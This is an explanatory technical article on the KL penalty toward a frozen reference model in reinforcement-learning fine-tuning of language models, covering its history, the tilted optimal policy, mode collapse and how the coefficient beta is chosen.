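# KL regularization toward a reference model in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

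## What the KL penalty is and where it came from

Developers build a large language model by first training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages, known as fine-tuning or post-training, train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. These stages often include reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

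During this last stage, the model may drift toward strange text that happens to score highly, or lose abilities it had before. A common remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's. This KL penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

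The policy, π, is the model being trained. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference model, π_ref, is the frozen copy.

### Where the score comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the method that most later work adapted. The team started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and paid contractors to write good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned the model to predict the text of these answers, much as it had learned to predict text in pretraining. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The reward model is trained so that the difference between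 two responses' scores approximates the log odds that a labeler prefers the first. A difference of 0 means the labeler is equally likely to prefer either response, and a difference of 1 means the labeler prefers the first about 73% of the time. Finally, the team ran reinforcement learning on the supervised model, with the reward model's output as the reward.

A reward model is a proxy for human judgment. The InstructGPT reward models were decent proxies on ordinary responses. They predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But a reward model may be unreliable on responses unlike any that the labelers ranked, because the training data doesn't constrain the scores there, and reinforcement learning searches for high scores among those responses too.

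Some tasks can be scored without a learned reward model. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare the final answer in a response with the known one, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes training on such verifiable rewards as the dominant way to improve the reasoning of language models. This kind of checker has far fewer errors to exploit than a reward model, which affects whether the KL penalty is worth using.

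### How the score changes the model

Ordinary neural network training follows the derivative of a loss with respect to the network's weights. Here no such derivative exists, since drawing tokens at random is a discrete step and the scorer may be an arbitrary program. Policy-gradient methods get around the obstacle with an identity:

∇ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

The right-hand side can be computed from samples, their rewards R, and the gradient of the model's log-probabilities. In effect, the update makes each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward. This gradient estimate is noisy, so practitioners subtract from each reward a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward for that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. If two responses to a question earn 1 and 0 and the baseline is 0.5, the first has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more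 likely, while the second has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely.

Two algorithms of this family appear throughout the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to push that ratio past a set limit. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping but drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The usual PPO recipe subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, and this difference changes the gradient.

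The KL penalty is easy to confuse with PPO's clipping. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that produced the current batch, which is only one update old. The penalty instead measures distance from the reference model, which usually stays fixed throughout training.

### The divergence, with numbers

Suppose that at some point in a response only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference sums, over the tokens a, the policy's probability times the log of the ratio:

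KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]
= 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5)
= 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike a true distance, it depends on the order of its arguments:

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is an average over samples from the policy, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is an average over samples from the reference model. Some papers swap these names, so it is safer to check the formula.

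More extreme probabilities show why the order matters. If the policy lowers the probability of "no" to 0.001, the reverse KL rises only to 0.685, and it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.693) even if that probability falls to zero. The forward KL jumps to 2.76 and has no upper limit. If instead the reference gives "no" a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the reverse KL is 2.76. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy lightly for dropping outputs that the reference would produce, and heavily for producing outputs that the reference almost never would. This suits the aim of preventing gibberish rather well, but the aim of preserving variety less well.

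Minimizing the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on a fixed dataset is the same as minimizing the forward KL from the data distribution to the model, as Lambert derives in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from his course on post-training. The model then has to spread its probability over everything in the data. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the reverse direction, in part because the available samples come from the policy.

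A response has many tokens, and the divergence that matters is the one between distributions over whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the log-ratio for the response is a sum of token log-ratios. The sequence KL is the expected value of that sum under the policy:

KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) = E[ Σ_t log( π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) ) ], with y drawn from π.

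Suppose the example has a second token, where the two models differ by the same 0.368 nats if the first token is "yes" and agree if it is "no". The policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time, so the sequence KL is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368, or about 0.70 nats. Small differences accumulate with length, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. An early choice also affects the later terms, because it determines which continuations the policy will visit.

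### The objective

With these pieces, the goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)),

averaged over prompts, where r is the reward and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single sampled response this amounts to replacing the reward with

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward of a response that the policy has made 100 times as likely as under the reference model. A response that the policy has made less likely gets a small bonus. The optimal policy has a closed form, which is the reference distribution with probabilities shifted toward high-reward responses.

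The penalty also splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y|x)] − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Subtracting the KL thus rewards the policy for text that the reference finds probable and, separately, for staying varied. The second part is why several of the early papers describe the penalty as an entropy bonus.

### Four papers and their fears

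Control theorists had studied this objective since at least 2007 under the name KL control, in which an agent maximizes its task reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences, mainly music. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, but 63% of the notes it generated fell in stretches of excessive repetition. So they wrote a reward by hand from rules of melodic composition and fine-tuned the network with it, using a frozen copy of the original as the prior.

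Earlier work had mostly used a data-trained model as a starting point and let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Jaques and colleagues objected that this discards what the model learned from data, does nothing to keep samples diverse, and relies on hand-written rewards that are too incomplete to use alone. A control run trained only on the music rules supported the first objection. The original model gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the value for a random choice among the 38 possible actions. The versions with the prior stayed closer to the data and still almost eliminated repeated notes.

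Their evidence for the entropy term was weaker. One variant rewarded only the log-probability under the prior, without the entropy term, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best full KL-control variant. In a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, the trained network produced more valid molecules than the original (35.8% against 30.3%), but they were simpler and heavy in carbon. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to carbon's high probability under the prior. This kind of penalty does not prevent shortcuts to which the reference model already gives high probability.

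Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the KL penalty to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles and Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human choices among four candidates. They used the penalty as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the KL term had to keep the continuations coherent and relevant to the passage. Without the penalty, in a test that used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, the samples became strings of adverbs and exclamation marks.

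A bug in the same project shows the limits of the KL term. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training kept the model close to natural language while optimizing for the text labelers rated worst. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The KL term kept this text fluent, but staying close to a reference model does not correct a wrong reward.

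In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarizing Reddit posts, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had used the pretrained model, or a copy further trained on novels, as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues used the model after supervised fine-tuning on summarization, and later preference training has largely done the same. They expected that without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto a single kind of output and produce outputs too different from those the reward model had seen. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model before quality fell, they trained policies with different values of β and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, predicted preference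 kept rising while actual human preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The experiment used an earlier version of their reward model, so the point at which quality began to fall is specific to that model, but the shape of the curve has become the standard picture of reward overoptimization.

By the time of InstructGPT, the concern had narrowed to over-optimizing the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty at every token, measured from the supervised model, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The fine-tuned models still did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team countered this by adding a second term that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. By the argument about supervised training above, that term is a forward-KL pull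 toward the pretraining data, so InstructGPT in effect used both directions of KL, reverse KL to limit overoptimization and forward KL to limit the loss of performance on those tests.

### The disagreement

Training on human preferences has mostly kept the penalty since then. For reasoning models, Lambert reports that many recipes built on verifiable rewards dropped it to speed up learning, and that in 2026 it is also disappearing from recipes for agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. The recipe for GLM-5, a Chinese open model, removed it entirely, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 train with no KL penalty and no reference model. Lambert argues that automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so the reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for the penalty no longer applies. Other teams still use a small fixed β.

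In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of implementing the penalty with samples drawn from the current policy. Three of them, including the one that GRPO popularized, give a gradient that does not match the intended objective. The fourth, also in common use, subtracts the plain log-ratio from the reward and gives the correct gradient. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the fourth produced better models than the versions with incorrect gradients, both on the training task and outside it. Some of the recipes that dropped the penalty may therefore have been using a faulty implementation of it.

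## What policy the penalized objective leads to

Judging whether an implementation of the KL penalty is faulty requires knowing where a correct one would end up. For a single prompt, a few lines of algebra settle this exactly. Write r(y) for the reward of a response y, leaving the prompt out of the notation, and J for the objective:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

Now multiply each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

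π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The reverse KL from the policy to this new distribution turns out to contain the objective. Since log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z,

KL(π‖π*) = E[log π(y) − log π*(y)]
= KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z
= log Z − J(π)/β,

which rearranges to

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z depends only on the reference, the reward and β, so β · log Z does not change with the policy. Since a KL divergence is positive unless its two distributions match, the objective has exactly one maximum, at π = π*, where its value is β · log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the same proof and calls π* the tilted distribution. The proof requires a reference that assigns every response some probability and a reward with an upper limit. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026)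 states the result for a finite set of responses and a fixed reference. If developers replace the reference during training, the optimum changes too.

The identity holds for every policy, so even if the network can't represent π* exactly, maximizing the objective still means finding the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those it can represent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradients of the objective and of KL(π‖π*) also match up to a constant factor, so each exact update reduces the divergence from π*. The penalty itself measures divergence from the reference, not from π*.

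At the optimum, the penalized reward r(y) − β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] equals β · log Z for every response, so no response has an advantage over any other and the policy gradient is zero.

### Two answers, one correct

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one correct with reward 1 and one wrong with reward 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The formula multiplies the correct answer's weight by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong answer's weight unchanged. At β = 0.25 the multiplier is e⁴, about 54.6, so the weights are 5.46 and 0.9, and the correct answer's probability rises to 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86.

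| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) | Correct answer's probability at the optimum | KL(π*‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The divergence levels off because a policy that always answers correctly is only ln 10, about 2.303 nats, from the reference. Such a policy earns the full reward of 1, but at β = 1 the penalty lowers its objective to −1.30. This is below the 0.1 that the reference scores without any training. The optimum scores 0.16.

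Dymetman turns the formula around to find the β that produces a chosen accuracy μ from a reference accuracy A:

1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − A)/A].

Reaching 90% accuracy requires β of about 0.23 when the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 when it is right half the time. But training uses one β for all prompts, which differ in difficulty. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy reaches 98% accuracy on a question that the reference answers correctly half the time, but only 5% on one that the reference answers correctly once in a thousand tries.

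### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, a belief about which response to give before seeing any reward. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, π* is the posterior, and Z normalizes it. In the two-answer example, the prior odds of the correct answer are 1 to 9. The evidence favors it by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore gives the evidence less weight, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that with strong penalties "the update is modest".

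Dividing the objective by β gives E[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref), which is at most log Z. Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound. Maximizing it is called variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute directly. Here the posterior is hard to compute because Z sums over every possible response. Training doesn't need the value of Z, because Z does not depend on the policy.

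Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that the penalty is more than an ad hoc fix for reinforcement learning. If a single response has the highest reward, a model that produces only that response maximizes the unpenalized objective. They call this distribution collapse and point out that neither perfect exploration nor a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would prevent it. With the penalty, the goal becomes a distribution over responses instead of a single best response. They conclude that this is why penalized training can keep the original model's fluency and diversity.

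They also separate the choice of the target distribution from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling, for example, can draw from π* without any training. In the two-answer example at β = 0.25, it draws answers from the reference, keeps every correct one, and keeps each wrong one with probability e⁻⁴, about 1.8%. Of the kept answers, 86% are correct, the same as at the optimum, and each takes about 8.6 draws on average. A penalized policy that reached its optimum would produce the same distribution with one draw per answer.

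The mathematics is older than its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for whole trajectories, and describes it as a known result, mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference. Korbak and colleagues add a Bayesian interpretation in which exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, though nothing requires that choice. For a dialogue system that must never curse, they offer the alternative of setting the probability of every text with a curse word to zero and leaving the other texts in their original proportions. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

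### Several correct answers

Most tasks allow more than one good response, and the formula for π* also fixes their relative probabilities. Z cancels when one divides the probabilities of two responses, which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

If two responses earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds relative to each other are the same as under the reference, whatever the value of β. Suppose the correct answer in the example comes in two versions, A with reference probability 0.09 and B with 0.01. The optimal policy gives A probability 0.773 and B 0.086 at β = 0.25, and 0.900 and 0.100 at β = 0.1. B becomes much more likely than under the reference, but A stays nine times as likely as B.

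Dymetman applies this to verifiable rewards. As β approaches zero, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the reference in KL(π‖π_ref). When β is exactly zero, every distribution over correct responses earns the maximum reward of 1, including one that always gives the same answer, and the objective favors none of them. In theory, an arbitrarily small penalty breaks this tie in favor of the filtered model.

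Dymetman also shows that training can't target the filtered model directly by minimizing the same divergence, the reverse KL. The filtered model gives wrong responses zero probability, while a language model gives every response a nonzero probability. The reverse KL from any such policy to the filtered model is therefore infinite, so it can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

### What the entropy term does

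The penalty's two parts, the entropy bonus and the reference's log-probability, shape the optimum in different ways.

Without the entropy bonus, the objective is the average of r(y) + β · log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. The policy that maximizes it puts all its probability on the response with the highest sum. In the example with one correct and one wrong answer, this policy is always wrong when β is above about 0.46 and always right when it is below, so the gradual trade-off in the table comes entirely from the entropy term.

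Removing the reference's log-probability instead gives the same optimum as using a uniform reference. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2024) notes that entropy regularization is this special case of the KL penalty. Versions A and B would then be equally likely, but all the strings that earn no reward would also be equally likely to one another. If the only correct answer is one sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ wrong sequences of that length. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer, the policy produces it half the time only when β falls to about 0.018. The reference's log-probability rules out gibberish, but it also brings in all of the reference's other leanings.

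The entropy term also curves the objective, so it has only one optimum. Zhao and colleagues show that this curvature reduces the number of samples needed to learn the optimum. When the reference covers the possible responses well, the number needed to get within a small ε of the best penalized objective grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in earlier analyses. The new bound also grows in proportion to 1/β, so the benefit shrinks as the penalty weakens.

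### Does the optimum itself collapse?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in training with verifiable rewards, where the model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in k attempts. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty protects against this, partly because they differ on what counts as collapse.

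*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalized objective has a unique optimum that gives every action some probability, because the objective is strictly concave and the reference gives every action some probability. The paper concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.1 in the two-answer example, the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.0004. Losing a wrong answer is harmless, but the formula suppresses in the same way a good answer that scores slightly lower than another.

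GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on how strongly the optimal policy amplifies small differences in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor of more than 10⁴³. On the scale of the InstructGPT reward models, a difference of 0.1 means that labelers would prefer the better response only about 52.5% of the time. Training that reaches the optimum therefore turns a very slight preference into a near certainty.

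When one response has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. In one simulation, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. The formula gives them equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value, the optimal policy favors the output with the higher reference probability, and below it, the one with the higher reward. In the simulation, the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

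Their other complaint concerns answers with equal rewards. The optimum preserves the reference's odds among correct answers, so lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimum multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability, and by that standard nine-to-one odds between A and B are a failure. Dymetman treats the same odds as ideal, since they retain as much of the reference as perfect accuracy allows. The stricter standard makes sense for someone who wants a model to explore unusual proofs or drug molecules. But the exact optimum keeps the variety the reference had among equally rewarded answers, so this complaint can't explain why a model becomes less varied than its reference within that group.

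GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimal policy gives every good response the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the good response most likely under the reference as an anchor. Every other good response gets the anchor's reward plus β times the amount by which the anchor's log-probability under the reference exceeds its own. With A as the anchor and β = 0.25, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.55, and the optimum gives A and B 0.46 each. But this cancels the reference's preferences among all responses that pass the threshold. A garbled response that passes becomes as likely as a clear one, even though one reason for having a reference is to keep text readable.

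In their test on open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with MARA and 3.88 with the ordinary algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.24. Its score from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45, but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve. In one drug-design task, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569), but a broader measure of structural variety fell from 67 to 59. The gains are modest, and some are within the noise.

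### What happens before the optimum

The optimum describes only the policy that training would reach if it ran perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies how the policy changes during training, and shows that without a penalty, policy-gradient training widens the gap in probability between equally good outcomes. A softmax policy turns one adjustable score per outcome into probabilities, and each training step changes an outcome's score by its probability times its advantage. The score of a common outcome therefore changes more than that of a rare one with the same reward.

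In the example with versions A and B, the average reward at the start is 0.1, so both versions have an advantage of 0.9. A's score rises by 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and B's by only 0.009. With exact gradients, A goes from 9 times as likely as B at the start to about 73 times as likely when accuracy reaches 90%, and about 240 times at 99%. At that point B's probability is about 0.4%, down from 1% before training, although B is correct and earns the full reward whenever it is sampled.

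The theorem behind Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable concerns expected reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy still makes A nine times as likely as B, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward that ratio. When A is 73 times as likely as B, B's penalized reward exceeds A's by β · ln(73/9), or about 2.1β. At β = 0.25 the difference is 0.52, large enough to have a clear effect on training. At β = 0.001 it is 0.002, and its effect is weakened further because B is rarely sampled. A tiny penalty therefore gives the same optimal odds among correct answers as a large one, but exerts almost no force toward them in a run of realistic length. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' remark that KL regularization only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

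An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training doesn't always reach the optimum of the penalized objective. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up outputting a single number. Most settled on 1, the number favored by the untrained model, which served as the reference. They present this as support for their theory, but the theory predicts that training preserves the reference's odds between 1 and 2 at every β. A run that stops producing one of the numbers fits that prediction only if the untrained model hardly ever produced it either. And since the optimum is unique, runs that settled on 1 and runs that settled on 2 can't both have reached it. The more natural explanation is the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

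One proposed remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its frequency among the sampled responses, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. In a two-dimensional grid world with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus settled mostly on one region. The corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. Because the correction works on final outcomes, it does nothing to preserve different derivations when a math problem has only one right answer.

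Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, also attribute collapse to training dynamics that push the probability of valid alternatives toward zero. They argue that the KL penalty forces the policy to copy the reference's entire distribution, so the penalty's gradient conflicts with the gradient that improves accuracy. Their method instead constrains the policy's support, the set of responses it can still produce.

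Others attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL has a reputation for being mode-seeking, meaning that an approximation fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of the target and ignore the rest. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames this tendency and adds a term that approximates the forward KL within each group of samples. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from approximations too simple to fit the target. A flexible enough model reaches the same target by minimizing either direction to zero, so they attribute the loss of diversity to the target itself. Changing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) changes the optimum but doesn't guarantee variety.

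Who is right depends on whether a language model can represent π*. Dymetman argues that it often can't, and cites proofs that for some simple checkers, no language model generating one token at a time can match the filtered model. His example has sequences of three tokens drawn from {0, 1, 2}, and a sequence is correct when its first and last tokens agree. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it picks the last token without access to the first. At β = 0.2, the best policy that gradient ascent found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. At both values, it gave little probability to the other six correct sequences, which together have about half the probability in the filtered model.

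Small values of β cause this collapse because they give accuracy more weight relative to closeness to the reference, and the easiest way for a limited model to be accurate is to repeat one correct answer. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. He also compares the collapsed policy with the one that minimizes the forward KL from the filtered model. The forward-KL policy is far closer to the filtered model, but it is correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference's 35%, while the collapsed policy is almost always correct. A model this limited must give up either accuracy or variety, and the choice of divergence determines which.

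Dymetman then repeated the experiment with a policy that could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. Gradient ascent starting from the reference model still collapsed when β was small, because the steep early gain in accuracy pulled the policy toward a single answer before it got near the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

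## How strong the penalty is and how it is set

Dymetman's small models collapsed or kept some variety depending on β, so a developer needs to know which values of β count as small. That depends on the recipe, since a value that dominates training in one may hardly matter in another. Published coefficients run from 0.0001 to 1.

### The scale of the reward

β is an exchange rate, the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through r(y)/β, so multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves it unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs. At β = 0.1, each nat therefore cost a tenth of a standard deviation. An automatic checker that returns 0 or 1 has a different scale, and the same β means something else there.

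*AlpacaFarm* (2023) settled on β = 0.02 for PPO with human preferences and 0.002 for PPO with simulated ones, and notes that suitable values depend on the scale of the reward and on when training stops. The reliability of the reward also matters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO could use a smaller β with a 70-billion-parameter reward model than with a 13-billion-parameter one.

Rescaling the reward during training can also change the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not divide the KL term. Suppose 64 responses to a question earn rewards of 0 or 1. If half are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 on the original reward scale. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.124, and the same β acts like 0.005. The penalty is thus weakest,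 relative to the reward, on questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later model from the same company, subtracts the average without dividing, so it doesn't have this effect. The effect also doesn't arise when the KL estimate is part of the reward, since any later rescaling then applies to the penalty too.

### The length of the response

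Because small differences accumulate over a response, a β that suits short answers can be far too high for long ones. For example, a reasoning model that drifts from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token has a sequence KL of 50 nats over a 5,000-token response. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 2.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a policy that is always right then has an objective of at most −1.5, while the reference's objective can't fall below 0. Under these rewards, no policy more than 1/β nats from the reference can beat it. Here the limit is 20 nats, or 0.004 nats per token.

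Subtracting the average KL per token from the reward would make the penalty 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is 5,000 times smaller than the summed penalty. For 5,000-token responses, this is the same as using a summed penalty with β = 0.00001. But with averaging, each nat of KL lowers the reward ten times as much in a 500-token response as in a 5,000-token one. A policy could also lower its average KL by adding text to which both models assign high probability.

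GRPO also has an average over length, but it works differently. Leaving out the clipping, the objective for one response of T tokens is

(1/T) · Σ_t [ Â · π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_old(y_t|x, y_<t) − β · KL_t ],

where Â is the response's advantage, π_old is the version of the policy that produced the samples, and KL_t is the estimated divergence at token t alone. In the example, the KL part comes to 0.0005 again, and it is tempting to conclude that GRPO's penalty is also 5,000 times weaker than a summed one. This is a mistake, because the factor 1/T divides the reward part as well. At the start of an update, the gradient is

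(1/T) · Σ_t [ Â · ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − β · ∇KL_t ].

If the KL terms were exact and early tokens did not affect later divergence, this would point in the same direction as the gradient of the advantage minus β times the *summed* KL.

GRPO leaves out each token's effect on the divergence that comes after it. In the earlier two-token example, the models disagreed on the second token only if the first was "yes". When the KL estimate is in the reward, the first token's update penalizes "yes" for the disagreement it leads to. In GRPO, the second token's KL term changes only the probabilities at the second position, so "yes" isn't penalized for that later disagreement.

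The omission matters more in long responses. Suppose one early choice leads to 30 further nats of divergence and another leads to 50. At β = 0.05, a summed penalty in the reward makes the second choice worse by 1.0, which is as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO only pulls each later token toward the reference and does not discourage the second choice.

Recipes also differ in how they weight responses of different lengths. Suppose a group contains one response of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000. DeepSeekMath's formula gives each response half the weight. The version in *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that reason with tools, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so the long response gets 90% of the weight. The weighting applies to both the reward and the penalty, so it changes which responses dominate the update but not the balance between the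 two terms.

### A price or a budget

Instead of choosing a price for divergence, a developer can choose how much to allow. The problem is then to maximize E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ δ, where δ is a budget in nats. The standard method for such problems, the Lagrangian, adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier:

E[r(y)] − β · (KL(π‖π_ref) − δ).

For a given β, the term β · δ is constant, so the best policy is the same π* as before. The constrained problem's multiplier is the β at which the KL divergence of π* from the reference is exactly δ nats. If a policy within that budget achieves the maximum reward, the constraint has no effect and the multiplier is 0.

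In the two-answer example, where the reference is right 10% of the time, a budget of 1 nat corresponds to β of about 0.33 and an accuracy of 69%. If the reference were right half the time, a policy that always answered correctly would be only 0.69 nats away, so the same budget would allow perfect accuracy with β equal to 0. A separate budget for each prompt would therefore need a separate β for each prompt, whereas a single budget for the average over prompts needs only one.

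Fixing the coefficient β and fixing the KL budget δ are equivalent at the optimum, but they respond differently when the reward's scale changes. If the reward doubles while β stays fixed, the optimal policy moves further from the reference. With a fixed budget, the policy stays the same and the multiplier doubles. The appropriate budget still depends on response length, since 10 nats is a large change to a sentence but a slight one to a 5,000-token solution.

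Some teams choose β by the KL divergence it produces. For example, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tuned β during safety training until the resulting KL preserved the helpfulness reward and kept the policy's entropy roughly constant.

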